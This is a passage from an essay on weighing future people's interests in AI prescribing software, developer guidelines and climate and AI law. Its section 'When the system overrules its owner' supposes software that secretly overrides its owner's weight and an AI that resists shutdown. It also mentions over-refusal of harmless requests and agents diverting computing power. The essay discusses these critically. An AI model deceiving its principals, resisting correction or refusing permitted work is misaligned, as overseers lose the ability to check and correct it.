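ω × (chance that it works) + (1 − ω) × (1 for a first-line drug, 0 for a second-line drug)

and recommend the drug with the highest score. A second-line drug therefore wins only if its chance of working is higher by more than (1 − ω) ÷ ω. If ω is 0.88, it has to be about 14 percentage points more likely to work. If ω is 0.92, about 9 points are enough, and if ω is 1, any advantage will do.

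The table compares the doctors with two versions of this algorithm.

| | Second-line drug | Drug that the bacteria resisted |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 33.6% | 11.9% |
| Algorithm with more weight on effectiveness | 28.2% | 9.0% |
| Algorithm with more weight on sparing second-line drugs | 1.0% | 10.8% |

Both versions do better than the doctors on both measures, but choosing between them still means favoring some patients over others. For every hundred patients, the last version writes 27 fewer second-line prescriptions than the one above it, but gives about two more patients a drug that won't work.

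Boominathan and colleagues also tried an older method that picks the drug most likely to work. It made very few mistakes but prescribed almost nothing except second-line drugs. The researchers thought such heavy use "would not be useful in practice". A system designed to serve only the current patient would do much the same.

Their score is only a rough measure of harm to later patients, because it counts no harm from first-line drugs. Yet the model learned that a patient who had recently taken one first-line drug should probably get the other. If every clinic cut its second-line prescriptions to 1 per cent, resistance to the first-line drugs would probably rise faster. The score also mixes later patients' interests with those of the patient being treated, since ciprofloxacin and levofloxacin can damage tendons and nerves.

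### Trials in hospitals

The Boston tests used old records, so no patient took a drug because the algorithm recommended it. The INSPIRE trials tested simpler software on real prescriptions in 59 American hospitals, all owned by HCA Healthcare. In the pneumonia trial, according to *Significant Publications on Infectious Diseases Pharmacotherapy in 2024*, a prompt appeared when a doctor ordered an extended-spectrum antibiotic, steering them towards the drug that guidelines recommended. Hospitals in the comparison group relied on training and coaching.

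*Can we rely on artificial intelligence to guide antimicrobial therapy?* reports that the prompts reduced days on extended-spectrum drugs by 28.4 per cent for pneumonia and 17.4 per cent for urinary tract infections, with no significant difference in safety. The researchers have since extended the approach to skin and soft tissue infections in a 92-hospital trial (Gohil, Septimus and colleagues, *INSPIRE Trial*, 2025).

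*Impact of clinical decision support software on empirical antibiotic prescribing* (Hatton, Quarton and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 15 hospital studies, including the first two INSPIRE trials, and found high-quality evidence that such software reduces broad-spectrum prescribing. The evidence on deaths was weak. The odds of dying were 24 per cent lower with the software, but the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from 43 per cent lower to 1 per cent higher. Most of the programs followed rules that people had written from medical guidelines, so these results provide little evidence about systems that learn from data.

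These results are good reason to think that counting later patients need not hurt present ones. They are weaker evidence that later patients benefit, because fewer broad-spectrum prescriptions help them only if resistance falls as a result. Lee and Blumberg point out that there is limited evidence on how such programmes affect whole populations, and no agreed way to measure resistance in a community.

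### What the weight does

An invented example shows how much depends on the weight given to later patients. Drug A cures 90 per cent of patients, and each use costs later patients an expected 0.02 cures because of resistance. Drug B cures 94 per cent, but each use costs later patients 0.10 cures. If *w* is the weight on later patients' losses, the software scores each drug by

chance of a cure − *w* × cost to later patients

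B wins if its 0.04 advantage for the patient is more than 0.08*w*, which means that *w* has to be below 0.5.

| Weight on later patients | Score of A | Score of B | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 0.94 | B |
| 0.25 | 0.895 | 0.915 | B |
| 0.5 | 0.89 | 0.89 | Either |
| 1 | 0.88 | 0.84 | A |

A system that serves only a self-interested patient sets *w* to zero and recommends B. For every thousand patients, B cures 40 more people now and 80 fewer later.

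A discount rate can have the same effect as a low weight. If a clinic values a later cure as highly as a present one but discounts at 3 per cent a year, it will choose B whenever the harm is more than about 23 years away.

The estimate of harm matters as much as the weight. If later patients lose 0.05 cures because of B instead of 0.10, B is the better drug even when *w* is 1. A clinic that wanted to prescribe B could therefore announce a high weight and quietly use a low estimate of resistance.

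Better predictions can make the choice of weight less important. Suppose B is 16 percentage points better than A for a quarter of patients and no better for the rest. Software that could identify that quarter would give B only to them. This would cure 94 per cent of patients, as many as if everyone took B, and the average harm to later patients would fall from 0.10 to 0.04. Any weight between zero and 2 leads to this choice, so people who disagree strongly about what they owe to the future could use the same software. This helps explain how the Boston algorithm could improve on doctors in both respects. Researchers are still working on such predictions. *ARMD-Predict* (2026), for instance, uses records from several American hospital systems.

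### Who chooses the weight

Software developers often leave the choice to the user. Boominathan and colleagues offer a range of policies, each best for a different ω, and let doctors pick one. Lee and Blumberg do something similar in a simulator for training AI systems to prescribe. It rewards a system with

(1 − λ) × (benefit to patients) + λ × (benefit to the community from low resistance)

and the user sets λ anywhere from 0 to 1.

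Setting λ to zero would not make every such system ignore later patients. If the developer trains the system to maximise cures over a whole run of the simulation, it has a reason to keep the drugs working, because resistance would reduce its later rewards. But patients who fall ill after the run ends do not affect its rewards, so the developer also has to decide how far into the future the objective should extend.

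Doctors implicitly choose a value for *w* even if they never think about it. *Using machine learning to guide targeted and locally-tailored empiric antibiotic prescribing*, a study at a Cambodian children's hospital, considers giving a second-line drug whenever the usual drug has more than a 21 per cent chance of failing. That threshold would have caught all 15 resistant infections in the test data, but 14 of the other 33 children would have received the second-line drug unnecessarily. Because the harm from future resistance is hard to quantify, the researchers suggest choosing a threshold by clinical judgment and calculating the value of *w* it implies. If the second-line drug always worked, a 21 per cent threshold would imply that using it once is about a fifth as bad as one failed treatment.

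TREAT, another program that recommends antibiotics, uses an explicit price for the damage each drug does through resistance. *Choosing wisely antibiotic treatment to reduce futile therapy* reports an average of $920 for doctors' prescriptions and $346 for TREAT's. Adding a rule that restricted seemingly futile treatment lowered the figure to $284, but the rule affected 46 of 463 patients. The researchers recommended using TREAT and holding a public debate. That seems wise, since some of the savings come from giving less treatment to people near death.

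A clinic's own interests may lead it to give later patients some weight, because a few of them will be its own. If it cares only about its own patients and expects to treat a fraction *s* of the people whom resistance will harm, it will give those people a weight of *s*. In the example above, it will choose drug A only if *s* is more than a half. A national health service might meet that condition for the next few decades, but a walk-in clinic in a large city would not. Neither has a selfish reason to protect patients who will fall ill after it closes.

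The clinic's doctors may care about later patients anyway. Bolton, Badea and colleagues (2022), in *Developing moral AI to support decision-making about antimicrobial use*, argue that prescribing software must balance the patient against the "wider and future society". They prefer a utilitarian approach, which adds up benefits and harms to everyone. They also say justice requires fair care for both present and future people. They note that most people who will ever need care probably haven't been born yet.

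Their measure of utility does not fit this conclusion, because it averages the happiness of people now alive. Suppose that half of the harm from resistance to each drug falls on the living. Counting only them would halve B's extra harm from 0.08 to 0.04, exactly equal to the benefit of its extra cures. Bolton and colleagues also compare one patient's benefit with the immense harm that resistance could do to everyone, which would make it hard to justify prescribing antibiotics to anyone. But a single prescription causes only a tiny part of that harm, just as Bob's purchase caused only a millionth of the damage from the coolant.

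*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) treats the choice of weights as a problem of combining many people's preferences. It shows how to maximise total welfare while limiting the harm to any person or group. A health service, for instance, might cap the average loss to later patients at 0.04 cures instead of using a weight.

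This method starts from the preferences people report, and people who are not yet born cannot report any. Somebody could report preferences for them, and it is fairly safe to assume they will want antibiotics that work. But a spokesman could abuse the role. For example, a company that sells drug A might claim to speak for future patients. Wojtowicz and colleagues study rules under which nobody gains by misreporting their own preferences, but these rules do not stop people from misreporting someone else's.

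In *A matter of principle?* (2025), Iason Gabriel and Geoff Keeling argue that AI should follow principles that come from a fair process and can be justified to the people AI affects, rather than simply do what its user intends. Großmann thinks this is more plausible than assuming one correct set of values, but objects that somebody still has to decide which process is fair.

One familiar test of fairness is to ask what people would choose if they didn't know their own place in the world. Suppose they knew they would need treatment but not whether they would fall ill now or in fifty years. They would choose drug A, because drug B prevents two later cures for every extra one it provides now. The test counts future people's claims without their taking part, but living people still have to run it and act on the answer, and a clinic can skip it to avoid finding out.

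### What developers tell general-purpose models

General-purpose models, such as Claude and the models behind ChatGPT, do too many kinds of work for a single formula like the one for antibiotics. Their developers instead write guidance on when a model should put other people's interests ahead of its user's, and train the model to follow it.

The January 2026 version of Anthropic's constitution for Claude tells the model to weigh the benefits of helping against harm to third parties and society. It lists considerations such as how severe and reversible the harm is, how many people it affects and whether they consented. In Bob's case, these favour future people, because the warming would last for centuries and none of its victims agreed to it. But the model should also consider how directly it would contribute to the harm and how much its help would add to what is already available. Bob could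 argue that he makes the decision himself and that any refrigeration engineer could have told him about the gas.

If Claude disagrees with a principal, the constitution allows it to object openly and refuse to help. Claude should not deceive the principal or sabotage the work, and it should not undermine legitimate human oversight even when it thinks doing so would be ethical.

The late-2025 versions of OpenAI's *Model Spec* rank OpenAI's own rules first, then instructions from businesses that build products on its models, and then instructions from users. OpenAI tells its models not to act solely to benefit humanity or to prevent harm to humanity at large. It reasons that such a goal could conflict with explicit instructions, and that people should decide together how to benefit humanity. A model trained this way can refuse requests that OpenAI's rules forbid, such as help with a biological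 weapon, but it has less room to refuse a lawful request because of what might happen in 300 years.

Bob's request for the cheapest legal refrigerant would look ordinary under either document. A model might well mention the climate, but Bob already knows about that.

Whoever runs a model may also be able to change how strongly it follows such guidance. *Constitutional adapters* describes turning Claude's constitution into small add-ons for other models, with a strength that the operator can adjust. At the standard strength, the add-ons made a small model better at resisting attempts to trick it into helping with harmful requests, but they also raised its refusal rate on harmless requests by 10 to 18 percentage points. The researchers did not test harm to future people. An operator who wanted fewer refusals would have a commercial reason to turn the strength down, just as a clinic might lower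 *w*.

### Preserving what later people may need

A model cannot account for a harm that nobody has thought of. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna et al., 2020) proposes a way around this, which is to give the system an extra reward for remaining able to carry out a range of possible future tasks. An irrigation system that used up the groundwater would be unable to water crops twenty years later, so its reward would fall even if nobody had told it to protect groundwater.

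The system can also earn this reward by stopping other people from using things up, for example by disabling a neighbour's pump. Krakovna and colleagues therefore compare each outcome with a default, such as the system doing nothing, and ignore any future task that would have become impossible anyway. In small simulated worlds, this version didn't interfere with others and avoided side effects better than the common method of penalising irreversible actions.

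But the default creates a problem for a shared resource. If the neighbours will empty the aquifer whatever the system does, watering crops in twenty years is impossible by default, and the system loses nothing by pumping too. If all 100 firms used this design and each treated the others' pumping as part of the default, all of them could go on pumping. A designer might fix this by defining the default as what would happen if every system of the same kind did nothing. Somebody would still have to decide how large the extra reward should be and how far into the future it should reach, as in the antibiotics case.

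### Would owners keep it?

An owner can switch to a competitor's product if a system gives future people too much weight. Suppose one clinic's system prescribes treatment A to protect later patients and cures 90 per cent of current ones, while a rival clinic prescribes B and cures 94 per cent. Patients who compare the two will choose the rival, and a software company that sells only the cautious program may lose the first clinic as a customer. Unless the law requires every clinic to consider later patients, the clinics that do so will lose business.

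This objection is strongest when owners lose a lot by protecting future people. HCA Healthcare adopted the INSPIRE prompts in many of its hospitals, and its patients were apparently no worse off. Where good predictions let most patients take a narrow-spectrum antibiotic safely, a clinic has little to gain by switching to more obedient software. The objection is stronger in the coolant case if every harmless gas costs noticeably more.

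It is also hard to connect a slow harm to a single request. A doctor who orders ciprofloxacin has plainly used a second-line drug, but a model that helps reschedule a factory's night shift may never learn what the factory makes. Sometimes nobody could know in advance that a request will contribute to harm. Großmann imagines an AI that helps a drug company improve how two proteins bind. The work is harmless until somebody discovers a germ that relies on a very similar bond, and then the same knowledge could help people do harm.

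A developer can see more than any single user, though. Bob's share of the damage was only about $141 in today's money, which seems too little to refuse a customer over. If all million owners use the same model, one decision by its developer about how the model treats refrigerants can affect $141 million of damage. Developers therefore have good reason to look for harms in the whole pattern of requests instead of only having the model assess each one separately.

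### When the system overrules its owner

Suppose a clinic sets *w* to zero and its software secretly uses 1. The software recommends A, which benefits later patients. The software is also misaligned, because it hides what it is doing from its principal. Großmann notes that recent definitions from OpenAI and METR count unauthorised or deceptive behaviour as misalignment whether or not it causes harm. That seems right to me even here, because the clinic cannot check whether the software's motives are good.

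The software could also be wrong. If prescribing B deprives later patients of only 0.05 cures, secretly prescribing A hurts present patients by more than it helps later ones, and the clinic cannot correct an error it doesn't know about. The danger grows with the system's power. An AI that would deceive its owner for the sake of people in 2300 might also resist being switched off, since it could do nothing for them afterwards. Future people would probably lose more from a powerful AI that nobody could correct than from a somewhat selfish clinic.

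Software can give later patients some weight without deceiving anyone. It could recommend A by default, explain how B would harm later patients, and let the doctor choose B anyway. A developer could go further and have the software openly refuse the worst requests. The INSPIRE prompts left the decision to doctors and still reduced the use of extended-spectrum drugs considerably, probably because most doctors already cared about resistance and needed only a timely reminder. A reminder would not have changed Bob's mind, because his AI had already told him what the gas would do.

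## Laws that bind owners on behalf of the absent

A law could stop Bob from using the gas even though he knows what it does and doesn't care. Governments agreed to a similar law in the Montreal Protocol of 1987, which restricts chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases that manufacturers once put in refrigerators and spray cans. CFCs destroy the ozone layer, which shields people from ultraviolet light, and some of them stay in the air for about a century.

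### The Montreal Protocol

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs would drift into the upper atmosphere, break apart and release chlorine that destroys ozone. British scientists reported a seasonal hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica in 1985. When governments signed the Montreal Protocol in 1987, researchers had not yet shown conclusively that CFCs caused the hole, but the richer countries agreed to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the century. In 1990 they agreed to give them up completely. Poorer countries got ten extra years and financial help. Members could not trade in CFCs with countries that stayed out, and every country eventually joined.

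Self-interest explains much of this success. The EPA estimated at the time that the treaty would cost the United States about $21 billion and bring it about $3.6 trillion in benefits, mainly by preventing deaths from skin cancer. Even if no other country had acted, the American benefits would have been about $1.4 trillion. Many of these benefits would go to people not yet born, but living Americans needed to receive only a little over 1.5 per cent of the $1.4 trillion for their benefits to exceed the cost. By contrast, the owners in the example of the 100 firms had a reason to stop only if more than a third of the loss fell on them.

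The industry was also easy to regulate. A few companies made most of the world's CFCs, and DuPont alone made about a quarter. DuPont had opposed restrictions for years, but it expected to sell substitutes, and a worldwide limit would keep cheaper rivals from undercutting them.

Some of these conditions hold for AI. A few companies build the most capable models, so governments know whom to regulate. But anyone can copy a model once its developer has published it, whereas somebody has to manufacture every tonne of CFCs. CFCs also do the same damage whoever releases them, while the AI that found Bob's gas could have found him a harmless one. A treaty on refrigerants would therefore deal with his case much better than a treaty on AI. Oil is harder to deal with this way, because replacing it costs far more than replacing CFCs did.

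The treaty also has a weakness that AI could make worse. Many manufacturers replaced CFCs with hydrofluorocarbons, which don't deplete the ozone layer but are powerful greenhouse gases. Governments added hydrofluorocarbons to the treaty only in 2016, through the Kigali amendment, 29 years after the original agreement. A law that lists forbidden substances permits all others, and an AI looking for the cheapest legal refrigerant will find the gaps sooner than a person would. A limit on how much any refrigerant may warm the climate would leave fewer gaps.

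### Living people who sue over later burdens

When politicians do too little, courts can sometimes make them do more. A 2019 German law required the country to cut greenhouse gas emissions to 55 per cent below their 1990 level by 2030. It set yearly limits through 2030 but left the government to decide later limits in 2025. Several groups, some of them including children, challenged the law in Germany's Federal Constitutional Court.

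The Federal Constitutional Court's *Order of the First Senate of 24 March 2021* (2021) held that people not yet born currently have no fundamental rights. The state has a duty to protect future generations, but nobody can bring a complaint on their behalf. The court also ruled that two environmental associations could not sue as "advocates of nature".

The German complainants won by relying on their own freedom after 2030. The constitution requires Germany to become climate neutral eventually, which means adding no more greenhouse gas to the air than it removes. Germany's temperature target also limits how much more carbon dioxide it can emit. Emissions before 2030 reduce what Germans can emit afterwards, so the later cuts have to be faster. Since almost everything people do causes some emissions, sudden cuts could restrict almost any freedom. Nobody can yet remove carbon dioxide from the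 air on a large scale, so a complaint in 2031 might come too late.

Suppose a country emits 10 units a year and can emit only 100 more in total. If it starts now and cuts its emissions by the same amount each year, it has 20 years to reach zero. If it changes nothing for eight years, it has 20 units left and only four years to reach zero. A 15-year-old complainant would be 23 when those four years began.

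The judges rejected the claim that Germany had failed to protect the complainants from climate change itself. They thought the legislature had leeway to choose its approach, and that measures such as flood defences could reduce the danger. Complainants from Bangladesh and Nepal lost altogether, partly because future restrictions in Germany would never apply to them. The Federal Constitutional Court's press summary, *Constitutional complaints against the Federal Climate Change Act partially successful* (2021), explains that the legislature had until the end of 2022 to specify how it would set targets beyond 2030.

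The ruling helps people born later because a fixed limit on total emissions turns a distant harm into a burden on people already alive. The same approach could protect groundwater. If the law set a permanent minimum level for the water table, heavy pumping today would leave a young farmer less to pump in her own lifetime, and she might be able to sue. Without the limit, she would lose nothing if the wells ran dry after her death. Nobody alive could bring such a case against Bob, because no law limits his gas and the damage is 300 years away.

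The German cabinet approved a new bill within two weeks of the ruling's publication. According to Clean Energy Wire's *Germany passes new Climate Action Law, pulls forward climate neutrality target*, parliament raised the 2030 target to 65 per cent, added a target of 88 per cent for 2040 and brought climate neutrality forward from 2050 to 2045. The court deserves only part of the credit. The law firm CMS's *In a bombshell and boost for climate action Germany approves amendment* (2021) attributes the speed to the coming election and the popularity of climate policy, and adds that Germany would have had to raise its 2030 target anyway.

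Three years later, parliament kept the long-term targets but loosened the yearly limits on sectors such as transport, as OSW's *Germany waters down its climate protection law* (2024) describes. The government no longer has to start an emergency programme whenever a sector exceeds its limit, according to Clean Energy Wire's *Germany's Climate Action Law begins to take shape*. Parliament thus loosened the part of the law that bound the politicians in office, since the target for 2045 will mostly bind their successors.

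### The world court's opinion

The International Court of Justice, which settles disputes between states, gave its own view in July 2025 on what states must do to protect the climate and what the legal consequences are if they harm it. The UN General Assembly had asked for the opinion, and its question mentioned present and future generations. The court's answer is not binding, as Carbon Brief's *ICJ* points out.

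In the opinion, the judges describe people alive today as trustees who should pass on decent living conditions. They use this idea to interpret other duties, not as a duty in itself. States must give "due regard" to the interests of future generations when they make climate policy. The judges also found that the principle that polluters should pay was not part of the law they had to apply.

The opinion has more force where private companies are involved. States must take reasonable care to regulate companies' emissions, and a state that grants licences to explore for fossil fuels may be breaking international law. A government could therefore be responsible for oil that a company found with AI, even if the company had every permit it needed. The judges also doubted that a state could escape responsibility just because many others had contributed to the damage, since scientists can estimate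 each country's share. Bob's country might have caused a large share of the coolant damage even though Bob caused only a millionth of it.

Lalonde (2026), in *Implications of the ICJ's Advisory Opinion on State Obligations around Climate Change*, regrets that the judges did not recognise future generations as rights holders. He also objects that courts can still usually act only after some harm has happened. In Bob's case, that could be centuries too late to prevent the harm.

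Both courts accept that governments should not wait for certainty when the damage may be irreversible. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (Druzin, Boute and Ramsden, 2025) uses this precautionary principle and the right to life to argue that states already have a legal duty to reduce the risk of human extinction from AI. The argument fits the gamble on superintelligence better than the groundwater case, because the gamble could kill people now alive. The world court's opinion came out a few months later and makes it harder to base a new duty on precaution alone, since its judges, too, treated precaution only as a guide.

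### Making developers pay in advance

Tort law also lets people sue those who injure them for compensation. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Gabriel Weil sees a gap in it, because he thinks most of the expected harm from advanced AI lies in disasters too large for anyone to pay for. A company worth $50 billion can lose at most $50 billion, so the threat of a lawsuit gives it no more reason to prevent human extinction than to prevent a disaster that would bankrupt it.

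The Berkman Klein Center's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic AI Risk* summarises Weil's framework, which has three parts. First, developers would be strictly liable, so they would pay for harm even if they had been careful. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, Weil compares this to the law on blasting with dynamite or keeping a tiger. Second, developers would have to buy insurance, and more of it as their models gained potentially dangerous abilities. Third, courts would award punitive damages, which go beyond compensation, after accidents that could have been much worse.

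An invented example shows how the punitive damages would work. Suppose a flaw in an AI system has a 1 in 100 chance of causing $100 million of damage, and a 1 in a million chance of killing a million people. If each death counts as a loss of $10 million, the expected harm is

$100 million ÷ 100 = $1 million from the smaller accident

$10 trillion ÷ 1 million = $10 million from the disaster

The developer could pay for the accident but not the disaster, so it has little financial reason to spend much more than $1 million on fixing the flaw. A court could correct this by adding $1 billion to the award if the smaller accident happens. A 1 in 100 chance of paying that amount adds $10 million to the developer's expected costs, which equals the expected harm from the disaster.

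This works only if preventing the small accident also helps prevent the disaster. Otherwise, as Weil acknowledges in the comments on *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, companies might eliminate the small accidents that serve as warnings and leave the larger danger in place. He would therefore make the damages depend heavily on how closely the two risks are linked. For instance, if halving the chance of the accident cut the chance of the disaster by only 5 per cent, a court might add $100 million instead of $1 billion.

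Weil's proposal could discourage developers from risking deaths in the next few years, because a living victim of a smaller accident can sue a company that still exists. Slow harm seldom has such a victim. If Bob's gas also made a warehouse worker ill, a court could in principle extend Weil's idea and add the climate damage to her award. If the gas had a 1 in 1,000 chance of injuring someone, the court would add $141,000, which is 1,000 times Bob's $141 of expected climate damage. But if the gas is safe to breathe, nobody can sue until the climate damage arrives, and by then Bob's company will almost certainly have closed. If 3 per cent of companies close each year, only about one in 9,300 lasts 300 years.

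Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung think tort law should mostly fill gaps until regulators act. Weil disagrees in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (2024) because he sees liability as the most direct way to deal with the risks developers impose on others. The case for regulation is stronger where the victims are absent, since a regulator can act without a plaintiff.

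A tax also works without a plaintiff. If Bob had to pay a $141 tax when he bought the gas, he would switch to a harmless gas that cost $100 more, but not to one that cost $500 more. The government would probably spend the money on people now alive, so the tax would protect future people mainly by changing what Bob buys. For harm that somebody can repair later, the law can require a deposit. American coal companies, for example, have to post a bond before they start mining, so that money is available to restore the land if they go bankrupt.

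### What AI laws count as a catastrophe

Newer laws deal with AI directly. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risk". Such a risk must be specific to the models' "high-impact capabilities" and able to spread "at scale across the value chain". It must also significantly affect the EU market, either through the models' reach or through "reasonably foreseeable negative effects" on public health, safety, fundamental rights or "the society as a whole", among other things.

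Bob's coolant might fall under this definition if he used such a model. The harm was foreseeable, because the AI predicted it, and the definition doesn't require the AI to disobey or the harm to come soon. But a developer could argue that the risk isn't specific to powerful models, since an ordinary search program could have found the gas, or that damage in 300 years doesn't affect today's market. In practice, the code the EU published to help developers comply singles out weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation. These duties probably wouldn't apply to Exxon's survey software, because it is not a general-purpose model.

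California's SB 53 is much narrower. It requires large developers to publish how they handle "catastrophic risk", which means a foreseeable and material risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of property damage, from "a single incident". In that incident, the model must also do one of three kinds of thing:

- give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
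- carry out a cyberattack, or something like murder or theft, with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision"
- evade "the control of its frontier developer or user"

The coolant does far more than $1 billion of damage, but over centuries and through a million owners, not in a single incident. SB 53 would not count the damage even if it all happened in one afternoon, because the AI doesn't help with a weapon, commit a crime or escape anyone's control.

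New York's RAISE Act originally covered "critical harm", which included "the death or serious injury of one hundred or more people". The harm also had to involve either a weapon of mass destruction or an AI that did something criminal without meaningful human intervention. Amendments in 2026 brought the law closer to California's, so it does not cover the coolant, for much the same reasons as California's.

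| Law | Status in October 2026 | Slow harm by a faithful AI | AI that escapes control and kills many people |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Duties on general-purpose models apply, with fines possible since August | Possibly covered | Covered |
| California's SB 53 | In force since January | Not covered | Covered |
| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect in January 2027 | Not covered | Covered |

These gaps would matter less if other laws covered the harm. A ban on the gas, for example, would bind Bob without mentioning AI. An AI law could still help reveal harms that nobody has banned yet. American chemical companies must already tell the EPA if they learn that a substance may pose a substantial risk to health or the environment. A similar law could make owners pass on their AI's warnings about severe long-term damage. Bob could avoid this duty by telling his AI not to look for such damage,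 so the law would also have to require a search.

### Representatives for future people

Somebody also has to ask for such laws and defend them afterwards. As mentioned earlier, Howard suggested appointing a living person to bargain for people not yet born. In the rancher example, this representative could sell the rancher permission to keep *h*° cattle and put the money into a fund for the farmer of 2090. That would avoid both an oversized herd and a complete ban, as long as the representative judged the harm correctly and nobody diverted the money.

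A few countries have appointed officials with weaker powers to represent future generations. In 2001, Israel's parliament created a commissioner for future generations who could ask for time to examine bills, but it let the post lapse after one five-year term. Hungary created an ombudsman for future generations in 2008 and merged the office into a general ombudsman's office about four years later. Wales has had a commissioner since 2016 who can review what public bodies do and make recommendations but cannot overrule them. Such offices are easy to abolish because the people they protect cannot vote to keep them.

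### The case against such laws

Protecting future people can require large sacrifices from people alive today. Replacing CFCs was unusually cheap, but the German judges accepted that cutting emissions could eventually restrict almost every kind of freedom. Laws that slow AI down could also delay medicines and other inventions that future people would want.

A badly aimed charge may do more harm than good. Pinter (2026), in *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline*, studies a different problem, AI agents that divert computing power from their owners' work. In his two-industry example, a small charge on AI capacity makes people better off if it falls on one industry and worse off if it falls on the other. This is a reason to tax the coolant or the carbon rather than every company that uses AI.

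Living people may also guess wrongly about what later people will need. In 1865 the economist William Stanley Jevons warned that Britain would run short of cheap coal. If Parliament had rationed coal for the sake of the twenty-first century, it would have saved a fuel that Britain has now almost stopped using. The rationing would have reduced global warming, but only by luck. It is much safer to guess that later people will need water, a stable climate and working antibiotics. A law can also preserve choices without predicting them, for instance by keeping an aquifer usable for either farms or cities.

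The most difficult objection is that future people may be much richer. If incomes grow by 2 per cent a year, people 300 years from now will be about 380 times as rich as people today, and an average income of $40,000 will have grown to about $15 million. If γ is 1 in Jones's model, an extra dollar does someone that rich only 1/380 as much good as it does someone today. A law that raised food prices today by making warehouses buy a more expensive refrigerant would then take money from poor people to help rich ones.

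But the estimate of Bob's share already allows for this. With γ at 1 and growth at 2 per cent, the greater wealth of later people accounts for two of the three percentage points in the discount rate that reduced his share from $1 million to $141. Lowering the $141 for the same reason would count their wealth twice. Growth might also stop, perhaps because of the damage itself, and even very rich people cannot buy back a climate or an aquifer that no longer exists. The objection is much stronger for damage that money can repair, such as a polluted site that a richer society could easily clean up, and there it may be fair to leave later people part of the bill.
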